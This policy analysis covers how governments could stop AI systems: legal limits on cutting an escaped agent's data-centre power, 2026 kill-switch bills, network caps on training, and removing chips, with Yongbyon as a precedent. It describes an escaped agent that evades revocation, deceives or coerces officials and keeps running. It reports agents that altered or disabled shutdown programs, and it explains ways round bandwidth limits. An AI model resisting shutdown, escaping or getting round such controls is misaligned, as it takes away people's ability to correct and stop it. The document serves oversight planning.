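Officials need legal authority to cut a data centre's power, as well as access to a switch. In October 2026, Colgan and colleagues at Brown University concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an escaped AI system's power fast enough. They see the courts as the realistic route if companies will not act voluntarily, and cutting grid power as a weak backstop at best.

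Their argument depends on the scenario of the mid-sized firm's cyber agent, in which every milder measure fails. The agent runs in a *colocation* data centre, a building whose owner rents space to many customers. The developer of the underlying model controls neither the agent nor the hardware, so it cannot shut the agent down. The agent keeps creating new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list of them to revoke. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the people trying to stop it.

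That leaves the operator of the building, the network carriers and the utility. A court could compel an unwilling operator, but getting an order takes time. Cutting the building off from the internet means reaching many private companies, and missing one connection could leave the agent online.

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways in which a power-cut order could fail, including difficulty finding where the agent is running, backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. They point to two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The agent could be hard to find partly because running a model takes far less computing capacity than training it, so the sites that could host an escaped agent are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it.

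The milder measures could fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the agent turns the company's own systems against it, or because officials disagree for too long about whether the agent is out of control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause any of these failures by deceiving or coercing the people responsible. Because the failures could share a cause, multiplying their separate probabilities would make the combined failure look much rarer than it is.

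The finding concerns only how fast officials could act within American law; an engineer could still physically open the breaker in moments. The paper also excludes a civilisational emergency, in which officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. The law would matter less in a long verified pause too, because a government that had agreed to one could pass the necessary legislation beforehand. But the argument is convincing for a sudden emergency of moderate size, and the generators would be a problem even if the law changed.

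Existing emergency powers over data centres' electricity would not stop a rogue AI system, because they are designed to protect the grid. Since January 2026, the Department of Energy has issued orders that let grid operators tell large users to switch to their own generators. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that PJM Interconnection, the largest American grid operator, had not used this power by July, although it had warned large users to be ready to switch within 15 minutes. In August, PJM proposed a procedure that would move data centres off the grid before households lost power. It said that it lacked the authority to curtail their supply itself, according to a Reuters report quoted on Slashdot. In October, federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centres bear more responsibility during shortages (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces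 Blackout Emergency*). All of these measures leave the computers on, so a rogue system could keep running.

### Matching the cut to the incident

Colgan and colleagues put cutting the grid supply last on their list because it is the most costly and least precise step. But a power cut can be precise. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes shutdown measures at every level, from hardware and buildings to software and communications. The measures at each level range from narrow to broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the entire site.

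The term "intervention owner" refers to whoever has technical control of a switch, who may not be the company that developed the AI system. The precision of a power cut depends partly on who that owner is. A utility can usually disconnect only the whole site, whereas the operator can unplug a single rack if someone knows which one. A power cut therefore needs to do less damage the more the operator cooperates.

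Before issuing an order, officials would need to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them. They would also need a way to check that it had worked. An address filter or a disconnected chip might cut off a criminal misusing a commercial model. An agent that has escaped without its deployer noticing may require several broader measures at once, and more coordination between the people who control them.

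Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches to the safety systems in refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. The comparison fits the shutdown itself better than the decision to trigger it. Refinery sensors can measure pressure and temperature against known limits, but no agreed instrument detects loss of control over an AI system, so people have to recognise the problem and decide what to do. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) also separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. Switching off hardware could only help in the first kind of case.

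### The American bills of 2026

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill on developers' shutdown capabilities, on 23 July. The Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering a slowdown or shutdown, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. An order could follow a loss of control, or unintended behaviour by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

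The bill would cover few companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the system must have cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and a company offering it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario would probably fall below the revenue threshold. The model's developer might be covered but would have no way to stop the agent.

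The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent did so during an internal OpenAI evaluation, using an unreleased model. The bill as written might therefore not cover this incident, which did most to draw attention to the bill.

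According to Roll Call (2026), a company could be fined up to $2 million a day for failing to maintain a shutdown capability and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. A system that only just met the revenue threshold would bring in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would be ruinous. But a system earning more than $7.3 billion a year would bring in more each day than the maximum fine. The fine alone would not make defiance unprofitable in that case, though the owner might still comply for other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits or of the incident itself.

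The AI Emergency Button Act, from the Republican senator John Kennedy, would also require an emergency stop but leave the switch mainly with developers. Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026) notes that developer control makes the final safeguard depend on companies that are competing to build ever more powerful models, while government control would give the state a great deal of power over private companies.

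Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. In September, Kennedy tried to fast-track his by unanimous consent, which any one senator can withhold, but his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, as Bolt (2026) reports approvingly in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*. Representative Tom Kean introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September. In late November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January, after which he would have to reintroduce it.

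His party will then be in a stronger position. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. President Trump has also resisted measures that he thinks could hold the industry back, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

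Governments elsewhere have not gone much further. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order telling state agencies to study how to persuade or require developers to build emergency stops. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch the same month, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). Sobel's amendment on shutting down data centres is therefore unlikely to succeed for now.

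### An order to a developer compared with a power cut

A developer that obeys a shutdown order stops running its software. This can be quick and fairly precise, and it works wherever the developer controls the machines, so nobody has to find the right building. But the accelerators stay on and ready for other work, and the order may not stop copies that someone else is running.

It also relies on software that the AI system might be able to change. Világgazdaság describes experiments in which AI agents had to complete tasks before a shutdown program interrupted them, and some altered or disabled the program. Even without such resistance, many businesses could not reliably stop their AI agents. ITPro reports a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

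Physically isolating the hardware avoids the software problem, because a model cannot use software to close a switch that has to be closed by hand. A system might, however, gain access to remote power controls. The order has to go to whoever runs the building, and that company may know nothing about the model. Officials also have to identify the machines and accept that anything else running on them will stop. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system rather than on how to carry out the decision. The American bills, for example, create a power to give orders but no procedure for isolating a data centre if the developer can't comply.

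### Harm to other customers and to the grid

The colocation building in Colgan and colleagues' scenario has other tenants, which might include a hospital's records system or a payment company. Cutting the building's power could cut off some of the same kinds of organisation that the agent is attacking. Businesses that depend on the model itself would lose it under either type of order. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that their work could be disrupted overnight.

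Estimates of the revenue lost to downtime range from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute, according to Fortune (2026). At $100,000 a minute, a day's shutdown would cost $144 million. This may be a small price for stopping an agent that is disabling hospitals, but it gives officials a strong reason to hesitate when a report is uncertain. An agent could use the delay to move elsewhere.

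Cutting off many data centres at once could also endanger the grid. Supply must match demand from moment to moment, so if a large load suddenly disappears, power stations briefly produce too much. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026), in *From Barrier to Bridge*, explain that grids have relied on millions of small customers whose changes in demand mostly cancel out, whereas one large AI training campus can draw as much power as a mid-sized city. In February 2025, 40 data centres simultaneously dropped 2,000 megawatts of demand. Mike Bryson of the grid operator PJM worries about a drop of 3,000 or 5,000, according to Gadget Review's *What Happens To The Power Grid If Thousands of AI Data Centers*.

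The grid risk is manageable in a planned pause. Operators can reduce the load over hours so that power stations have time to adjust, and can move the workloads of hospitals and other customers to different machines before cutting the power. In an emergency there may not be time for this, so a government that wants the option of a fast shutdown would have to prepare for it. Putting AI accelerators on separate circuits from ordinary servers, with their own switches, batteries and generators, would help. An operator could then cut power to the accelerators without taking hospital records offline.

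## Disconnecting the network between chips

Disconnecting the network is more selective than cutting the power, which stops all work on a circuit. The accelerators keep running, but those in different servers can no longer work together on one large job. Training a large model depends on the connection between servers far more than answering customers' questions does, so a government might hope to halt the training of new models while hospitals and businesses keep using the old ones. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include restrictions on the speed or delay of the links between chips.

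### Why training needs fast links

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In each training step, a program runs the model on a batch of text, measures its errors and calculates how to change each parameter to reduce them. These calculated changes are called *gradients*.

To train faster, developers put copies of the model on many servers and give each copy a different share of the batch. Each server computes different gradients because it processes different text. The servers have to average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy before they start the next batch, or the copies will diverge.

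Suppose two servers are training a model with 70 billion parameters. Each parameter has one gradient, stored as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, so a full set of gradients takes up 140 gigabytes (GB). At every step, the servers send each other their full sets at the same time. A server with eight H100s typically has eight fast network ports of 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) each, or 3,200 Gbit/s in total. A byte is eight bits, so the exchange takes 140 × 8 ÷ 3,200 = 0.35 seconds. At 25 Gbit/s, it takes 140 × 8 ÷ 25, or about 45 seconds.

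| Speed of the link | Where this speed occurs | Time to exchange 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 Tbit/s | All eight fast ports of an H100 server | 0.35 seconds |
| 25 Gbit/s | Threshold in the draft treaty | 45 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | Ordinary office network | 19 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | Cap proposed for isolated groups of chips | 13 days |

Whether 45 seconds matters depends on how long the servers compute between exchanges. If they spend ten minutes on each batch, they lose little time. But a large run divides each batch among so many chips that the computing takes only seconds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained on groups of 128 H100s. A batch took about 6.2 seconds, and the gradients filled about 810 GB, so each group had to send and receive about 131 GB every second.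 With 25 Gbit/s per group, a single exchange would take more than four minutes, and the run would last roughly 40 times as long. Training over slow links is therefore still possible, but it takes so long that the owner might give up, or that inspectors have time to notice.

### What there is to unplug

The quickest option is to pull out the cables. Each takes seconds to remove or put back. A hall of 10,000 accelerators has many thousands of cables, so a crew might need days to reconnect and test them all. An owner in a hurry could reconnect part of the hall first.

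Removing the optical modules at the ends of the fibres has the same effect, and the owner can't undo it without getting the modules back or replacing them. The modules are small standard parts, so an owner could keep a hidden stock or buy more. Removing them doesn't affect copper links, which are common over short distances and join the 72 accelerators in a GB200 NVL72 rack.

Network cards are inside the servers, so someone has to shut down and open each server to remove them. This is slow in a large hall, but reinstalling the cards is just as slow.

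Switches are fewer and larger than cables. They are usually arranged in layers, with the lowest layer connecting nearby servers and the higher layers connecting those groups to each other. Removing only the top layers splits the hall's network into separate groups, each of which may still contain hundreds of accelerators. Removing the lowest layer as well isolates every server or rack. Inspectors therefore need to know the network's layout to determine what removing a switch has disconnected.

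Inspectors can also leave the equipment in place and fit locking plugs into the empty ports. This is cheap and easy to check by eye, but someone with pliers can remove the plugs. Turning the ports off in the switch's settings is weaker still, because an administrator can turn them on again from another building.

Besides its fast ports, a server usually has a separate connection for reaching stored data and a slower one for remote management. Whichever part of the fast network is disabled, gradients can still travel over these other connections, though poorly. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a similar problem inside the server. If the direct links between accelerators are restricted, data can still pass through the ordinary processor, so they expect the restriction to slow training but not prevent it.

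Disconnection is also harder to confirm from outside than a power cut. The chips still use electricity and give off heat while they do permitted work, so a power meter or a thermal image shows little about whether the cables are connected. Someone has to look inside the data hall, in person or through cameras.

### Links too slow for training

Removing every link would make the chips useless for most customers, because questions have to reach the model and answers have to come back. A slow link can carry these but not the gradients that chips exchange during training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing accelerators into *pods*, with fast links inside each pod and a very slow link between the pod and everything else.

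The proposal depends on text needing little bandwidth. Models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify any one. A pod of 128 H100s that reads 40,000 tokens a second therefore needs to receive only 85 kilobytes a second. Training the same model needs 131 GB a second for gradients, about 1.5 million times as much.

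The catalogue sets its cap between these two figures, at 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), or 125 kilobytes a second, in each direction. This is slightly more than the pod needs to answer questions. The cap is far below what ordinary training needs because the calculation allows for methods that reduce the traffic 10,000-fold. Even with those methods, training at Llama's pace would need about 100 times the permitted speed.

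Developers can also divide the model among pods, so that each pod holds some of the layers and passes intermediate results to the next. This needs less traffic than exchanging gradients. The catalogue estimates that a chain of 128 pods under the cap could train on 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 if better methods cut the traffic a hundredfold. Meta's run processed about 2.6 million tokens a second.

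With a cap of 1 Mbit/s, loading Llama into a pod's memory would take about 75 days. The catalogue suggests a physical switch, visible to inspectors, that occasionally allows a fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. Without rules for those periods, such as letting data in but not out, pods could use them to combine their training progress. Models that produce images or video may also need more bandwidth than the cap allows.

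The equipment has to be much slower than standard network cables, which usually carry at least 1 Gbit/s, a thousand times the cap. A hidden radio device as fast as a 5G phone could bypass the limit, so the catalogue suggests enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shell that blocks radio signals. Inspectors would also have to check where the cables came from, in case someone had altered them to run faster.

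The catalogue rates the idea as highly feasible within two years. It is attractive partly because inspectors don't need to see the model, the code or the data. But an owner who controls the building can undo it by changing the network equipment. The catalogue counts this as both an advantage and a weakness, since states could easily relax the limit if large training runs became safe, but could also easily abandon it.

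### RAND's fixed set

The pod proposal adapts an earlier design, the *fixed set*, which puts the limit into the chips. Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed it, among other designs, in a January 2024 working paper on hardware that could help governments control the use of AI chips. According to the paper's subtitle, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, they wanted technical solutions that would allow exemptions from American export controls.

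O'Gara and colleagues describe a design in which the manufacturer assembles a pod of chips and authorises each chip to connect only to the others in it. The chips exchange data quickly within the pod but very slowly with anything outside. A *root of trust*, a protected part of the hardware on which the other security checks depend, confirms that the connections are genuine. The chips also test for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find one.

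A buyer could use such a pod for modest jobs but could not combine a hundred pods into a supercomputer. This would suit export sales, where no inspector can visit to check the cables. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, for example, proposes letting some less trusted countries buy more chips if these have a new high-security certificate. A faster cable would not undo the fixed set, so the reversal time would depend on how long an expert takes to defeat the chips' protection.

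Chips and network equipment fail regularly in large clusters, and a pod that accepts no new members shrinks with each failure. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether anyone could update the list of permitted chips securely. They also describe an alternative in which each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks its partners before exchanging data, and a regulator could raise or lower the cap on the number of partners. This is more flexible, but it adds a mechanism for raising the cap that an attacker could target.

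Another difficulty is that each component, such as a card or switch, can detect only what is directly connected to it, not the whole network. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could encrypt everything they send, so that only chips with the right keys could read it. Whoever issued the keys would then control how many chips could communicate with each other. The H100 can already encrypt traffic between itself and the server's processor, but its faster links to other accelerators would probably need additional circuits to encrypt traffic.

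Another weakness of the design is that an owner who wanted to join two pods might need to defeat only a few devices, which could then pass combined gradients between the pods. If each chip needed its own permission to run, the owner would have to defeat the lock on every chip.

No chip with an enforced fixed set exists. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates limits built into chips as speculative, the lowest of four grades of feasibility, but considers external limits on cluster size achievable in the near term. He also describes a proposal to limit communication between a pod and the outside to less than 1 GB a second. If that limit applied to each chip, a pod of 128 chips could exchange 128 GB a second with the outside, almost exactly what Llama's training required. A useful limit would therefore have to cover the pod's total external traffic.

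### The 25 Gbit/s bound in the draft treaty

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses a link speed of 25 Gbit/s as one test of whether chips count together towards the limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities. The owner may keep faster links, provided that inspectors can monitor the site.

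Chips in the same place already count as one cluster, so the bandwidth test mainly matters for chips in different buildings. According to the draft's notes, 25 Gbit/s is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary owners' chips would not become part of a cluster by accident. The drafters also wanted the threshold to be low enough to hinder training spread over several small, unmonitored sets of chips.

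American policy has used bandwidth in a similar way. Ansari notes that an executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, required reports on very large clusters networked at more than 100 Gbit/s.

Article VII of the draft treaty would let the inspecting agency restrict the bandwidth and delay between chips, or between chips and the rest of the data centre, to separate permitted inference from forbidden training. The draft gives no figure for these limits. The 25 Gbit/s threshold would be a poor choice, since it is 25,000 times the catalogue's cap for a pod.

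### What an isolated group can still train

Disconnection prevents groups of chips from working together, but each group can still train on its own. A single GB200 NVL72 rack can perform about 180 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second (180 PFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers, about as many as 182 H100s. Training programs achieve only part of this theoretical speed. At 40%, the rack would perform 7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second and reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 160 days.

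The same calculation for other groups, all at 40% of their 16-bit speed, gives these times:

| Group with no outside links | H100-equivalents | Time to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tray of a GB200 NVL72 | 10 | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| Two servers with eight H100s each | 16 | 6 months | 5 years |
| Pod of 128 H100s | 128 | 23 days | 7.5 months |
| One GB200 NVL72 rack | 182 | 16 days | 160 days |
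| Fully connected hall | 10,000 | 7 hours | 70 hours |

The draft caps further training of an existing model at the lower figure of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which a rack could exceed in a little over two weeks. Training with 8-bit numbers can roughly halve all these times, which largely explains why the drafters estimate two years for 16 H100s rather than five.

Isolating racks still extends the time needed to break the ban from about three days to more than five months, which gives monthly inspections a chance to catch a violation. But isolating racks isn't enough on its own to enforce the ban, and neither are the catalogue's pods of 128 H100s, which suit a higher threshold than the draft treaty's. Isolating smaller groups of chips would require removing the rack's internal switches. This would leave 18 trays of four accelerators, and each tray would need about eight years to break the ban.

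Isolating racks also doesn't reduce the number of training runs. A hall with 55 isolated racks could train 55 separate models at once. The owner could not easily merge these models into one much larger model, but could compare 55 training methods and use the best one after reconnecting the racks. This is another reason a limit on links needs to be paired with a limit on research.

### Training with infrequent communication

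All these figures assume that groups either exchange gradients at every step or don't communicate at all. In other methods, each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps before combining its changes with the others'. The best known is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication). It helps ordinary developers, who may not have enough power at one site for all their chips, but it weakens any control that depends on slow links.

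Early tests of training with infrequent communication had mixed results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that a model with 150 million parameters performed about as well as one trained normally, although its copies communicated only once every 500 steps. In a later test with 1.1 billion parameters, performance was slightly worse when the copies communicated every 125 steps, and it fell further when they communicated every 500.

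DiLoCo did better in larger tests. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) derives formulas that predict how its performance changes with model size, then tests them on models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. Both DiLoCo models made smaller errors on test text than models trained in the ordinary way on the same amount of data, and total communication fell by a factor of more than 100.

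Reducing total traffic doesn't necessarily allow slower links, because each exchange may still involve the whole model at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a method for lowering this peak in traffic. The method trained models with billions of parameters to similar quality using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

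A hundredfold saving would undo most of the effect of a 25 Gbit/s limit. In the Llama example, the exchange would average 2.6 seconds per step instead of more than four minutes, so training would take at most about 1.4 times as long as normal, rather than 40 times. Under the 1 Mbit/s cap, the same run would still be about 10,000 times slower than normal. The effect of a limit therefore depends heavily on the speed chosen.

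This comparison extrapolates beyond the evidence, since Llama has 40 times as many parameters as the larger model in the 2025 test. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter (a common rule of thumb) takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. This is just above the level at which the draft treaty requires states to report a run in advance, and about 1% of the level at which it bans training. The published results don't prove that the methods work as well on the largest models, but the trend from 150 million to 10 billion parameters gives little reason to expect a sudden failure.

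Ansari cites a warning that limits on networking are becoming less useful as these methods improve. The catalogue, however, says researchers are unlikely to close the whole gap between the traffic of training and that of answering questions, although regulators may have to lower the cap over time. Both views fit the evidence, because the warning applies mostly to generous limits and the catalogue's cap is extremely tight. Nobody has tested that cap on a working data centre.

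Slow-link training also makes the size of a cluster harder to define. A single run might use several buildings, perhaps in different countries, with no unusual cables between them. The catalogue concludes that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, with around 5,000 chips, because several could act as one. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes further and lists distributed training among the research that states would have to control or ban. Such restrictions would be difficult to enforce because the basic methods are already public and have legitimate uses.

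### Work that needs little communication

After disconnection, a model can mostly keep answering questions as long as it fits within one isolated group of chips and the group keeps a slow link to the outside. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 GB at 16-bit precision, more than the 640 GB of memory in a server with eight H100s. An isolated server therefore could not run that version efficiently, but it could run one compressed to 8-bit numbers. Very small groups would restrict the use of the largest models, but not of smaller or more heavily compressed ones.

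Generating training data is similar, because each server can work alone. A model can write millions of practice problems, attempt to solve them and keep the successful answers for training another model. The finished text takes up little space, so it is easy to send out. The catalogue warns that this work could become most of the computing behind a new model, with updates to the model's parameters only a small part. Slow links would then not hinder most of the work. The final training would still need a connected group of chips, but possibly a much smaller one, and the owner could do it at another site.

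Completely disconnecting groups of chips, with no slow link left, stops a run that depends on the groups exchanging results. It also stops customers from using the models remotely. An isolated group can still train a smaller model or generate data that someone later carries out on a storage drive. To prevent that transfer, inspectors have to control the drives as well as the cables.

In an emergency, the internet connection matters more than the links between chips. An escaped AI agent that fits on one server can continue its attacks as long as that server can reach the internet, even if technicians have removed every other link in the hall. Cutting the internet connection would stop the agent from reaching its targets from that machine, but it would keep running until someone cut the power, and any copies elsewhere would be unaffected.

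## Removing, storing and destroying components

Cutting the power or unplugging the network leaves all the equipment in the hall, so the owner needs only staff and time to restart it. If inspectors remove parts, the owner must also recover or replace them. The delay depends on which parts inspectors take, who keeps them and whether they still work.

### Which parts to take out

Inspectors would ideally remove a part that the hardware can't run without and that the owner can't replace. Accelerators fit this description best. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors in them, and two or three companies supply most of their fast memory.

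Technicians would rarely take accelerators out one at a time. The eight in a typical H100 server share one large board, which comes out as a unit. In a GB200 NVL72 rack, each tray holds four accelerators and slides out. Removing individual H100s means unscrewing heat sinks and separating delicate connectors, which is slower and more likely to cause damage.

The judgements in this table come from how the equipment is built, not from a trial:

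| Part | Scarcity | Substitute | Damage from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator board or tray | Very scarce | Older or slower chips, in larger numbers | Rare if the board or tray stays whole |
| Switches inside a GB200 rack | Scarce, because they fit one design | None as fast; trays can still use the slower network between racks | Rare |
| Network card | Fairly easy to buy | A slower card | Rare |
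| Power shelf | Fairly easy to buy | Any supply with the right voltage and enough current | Very rare |
| Cooling connection | Easy to buy | Other hoses and couplings | Some risk of leaks, and of corrosion in drained pipes |

A power shelf is a drawer of power supplies that serves a whole rack. Removing the shelves disables the rack, and there are fewer of them to handle than trays. Disconnecting the coolant also stops a liquid-cooled rack very soon. But an owner could buy or improvise replacements for both, so neither method delays a restart much longer than locking a switch open.

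### Estimating the reversal time

The reversal time is the time needed to recover the components, refit them and test the result. Refitting is the easiest part to estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors have removed 10,000 server trays and locked them in a storeroom next to the hall, and that one technician needs an hour to refit each tray. A hundred technicians working ten hours a day would refit them all in 10 days, and 500 would do it in two. Testing would take additional time.

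The owner may not need all the trays, however. A GB200 tray is equal to about 10 H100s, so the 1,000 trays refitted on the first day would match the hall of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which could break the draft agreement's training ban in about 28 hours. If everything worked the first time, the owner could finish the forbidden run less than two days after opening the storeroom. Testing would probably take longer than that, because a large cluster rarely works properly when first reassembled. But inspectors should still base their estimate on the least hardware the forbidden run needs.

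The answer changes much more with the place where the trays are kept:

| Location of the 10,000 trays | What the owner has to do | Illustrative reversal time |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed storeroom on site | Break the seals and refit the trays | 10 days, plus testing |
| Warehouse in the owner's country, with foreign guards | Expel the guards, fetch the trays and refit them | About two weeks, plus testing |
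| Another party's territory | Persuade the custodian to return them, or buy replacements | Months to years |
| None, because inspectors destroyed them | Buy or make replacements | Months to years |

### Storage on site or with another party

Owners would accept on-site storage most readily because they keep their property, nobody has to move delicate equipment by road, and no rival can examine it. But the owner still controls the building. Seals and cameras on the storeroom can warn other states if the owner's technicians enter, but they can't keep the technicians out.

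Foreign guards at a warehouse in the owner's country give better warning if the owner tries to take the parts back, but they add little delay because the government can send them home. If the parts are held abroad, the owner can't recover them without the custodian's consent. Replacing them may also be difficult if inspectors track every new chip from the factory to a declared facility, as in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement.

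Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, note that a state could get round customs tracking by using older chips or making its own. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging domestic chip supply chain. Sending accelerators abroad would therefore restrain China less than it would a country with no chip industry.

A custodian could also misuse the equipment. In 1917, the US Navy seized the radio stations it had been supervising and used them for its own traffic. A state holding a rival's 10,000 trays could install them in its own data hall, study them for trade secrets or return them with hidden modifications. The owner would presumably want its own seals on the crates and observers at the warehouse.

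Power shelves and hoses would tempt a custodian less because they do no computing, but they are the easiest parts for the owner to replace. The switches inside GB200 racks may be the best compromise, because they are hard to replace and of little use to a custodian without matching racks. Without the switches, each tray can still do small jobs, but a single tray would need about three years to break the training ban using 8-bit numbers, or about eight years using 16-bit numbers.

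### Yongbyon, 2007–2013

North Korea's nuclear centre at Yongbyon shows how long removing equipment can delay a government that wants it back. In October 2007, North Korea agreed with the United States and four other countries to disable the centre's three main plutonium facilities. These were a plant that made fuel, a small reactor that produced plutonium in the fuel, and a reprocessing plant that extracted the plutonium.

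Arms Control Today's *NK Shuts Down Reactor; Talks Progress* describes disablement as altering North Korea's nuclear facilities so that restarting them would take additional time and effort. Possible steps included drilling holes or pouring concrete in key areas. The parties mostly chose milder measures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (2012), American officials wanted a restart to take 12 months.

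Work began in November 2007. North Korean workers, under American supervision, took out furnaces, tanks and lathes from the fuel plant. At the reprocessing plant, they cut two of the four steam lines and removed the machinery that moved and cut up spent fuel. At the reactor, they cut cooling pipes and began unloading 8,000 fuel rods.

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, inspected the work in February 2008. In *Report of Visit to the Democratic People’s Republic of North Korea (DPRK)* (2008), he writes that North Korea was storing all the removed equipment, so it could restart the facilities if the agreement collapsed. About a quarter of the reactor's fuel had been unloaded by then, and he estimated that restarting all three facilities would take 6 to 12 months.

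Hecker thought this could rise to 12 to 18 months if workers unloaded the rest and North Korea gave up the use of its unused fuel rods. Bending those rods would add several months to a restart, because workers would have to recast and machine them again. Selling them abroad would add about a year, because the fuel plant would have to make new uranium metal. Sending the rods away would therefore have gained more time than damaging them and leaving them with their owner, but North Korea neither bent nor sold them.

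The first reversal came in 2008, during a dispute over when the United States would remove North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. North Korea stopped the disablement work in August. In September, it asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, to remove its seals and surveillance equipment from the reprocessing plant. The IAEA (2008) announced on 24 September that it had removed them.

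By then, workers had begun moving equipment out of storage. Crail reports in *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant* that Hecker thought the reprocessing plant could restart about a month after workers reinstalled the equipment. The plant was the least disabled of the three facilities, because most of it contained highly radioactive waste that made further work there unsafe. The two governments reached a deal in October, and the equipment was back in storage by November.

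The agreement failed for good in April 2009, when North Korea expelled the inspectors. North Korea later announced that it had reprocessed all 8,000 fuel rods by the end of August. If so, restarting the plant and reprocessing the rods took about four and a half months. Outsiders could not check this, but it is plausible, since the Congressional Research Service cites estimates of six to eight weeks for the restart and three to four months for the reprocessing. The rods would have yielded 7 to 8 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about one weapon.

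The reactor stayed off for longer, six years, but for most of that time North Korea chose not to restart it. North Korea announced in early April 2013 that it would restart the reactor, and satellite images from 31 August showed steam rising from the turbine building, according to 38 North's *North Korea Restarting Its 5 MW Reactor* (2013). VOA reported that the IAEA also saw steam and cooling water from late August. The restart therefore took about five months from the announcement, less than half as long as American officials had wanted it to take, although North Korea may have begun preparing earlier.

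The disablement still seems to have slowed the restart, perhaps from weeks to months. North Korea had shut the reactor down in 1994 under an earlier agreement, without removing its essential parts. It expelled inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced on 6 February 2003 that the reactor was running. The comparison is rough, since the reactor was ten years older in 2013.

The most dramatic step, the televised demolition of the reactor's cooling tower in June 2008, achieved little. Rebuilding the tower might have taken six months, but engineers instead connected the reactor to a new pump-house, built for another reactor nearby, and cooled it with river water. Losing the tower also made the reactor harder to monitor, because analysts had used its steam as a sign that the reactor was running. Destroying a data hall's cooling equipment could fail in the same way if the owner can bring in portable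 chillers.

Neglect during the 1994–2003 freeze did more damage than planned. Hecker reports that part of the fuel plant deteriorated so badly that North Korea abandoned the building. He expected the later ban on maintenance to make a restart harder each year. Accelerators in dry, sealed packaging would probably survive much better than chemical equipment, so inspectors couldn't rely on decay to disable them.

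### Iran's centrifuges and the Arak reactor, 2015–2017

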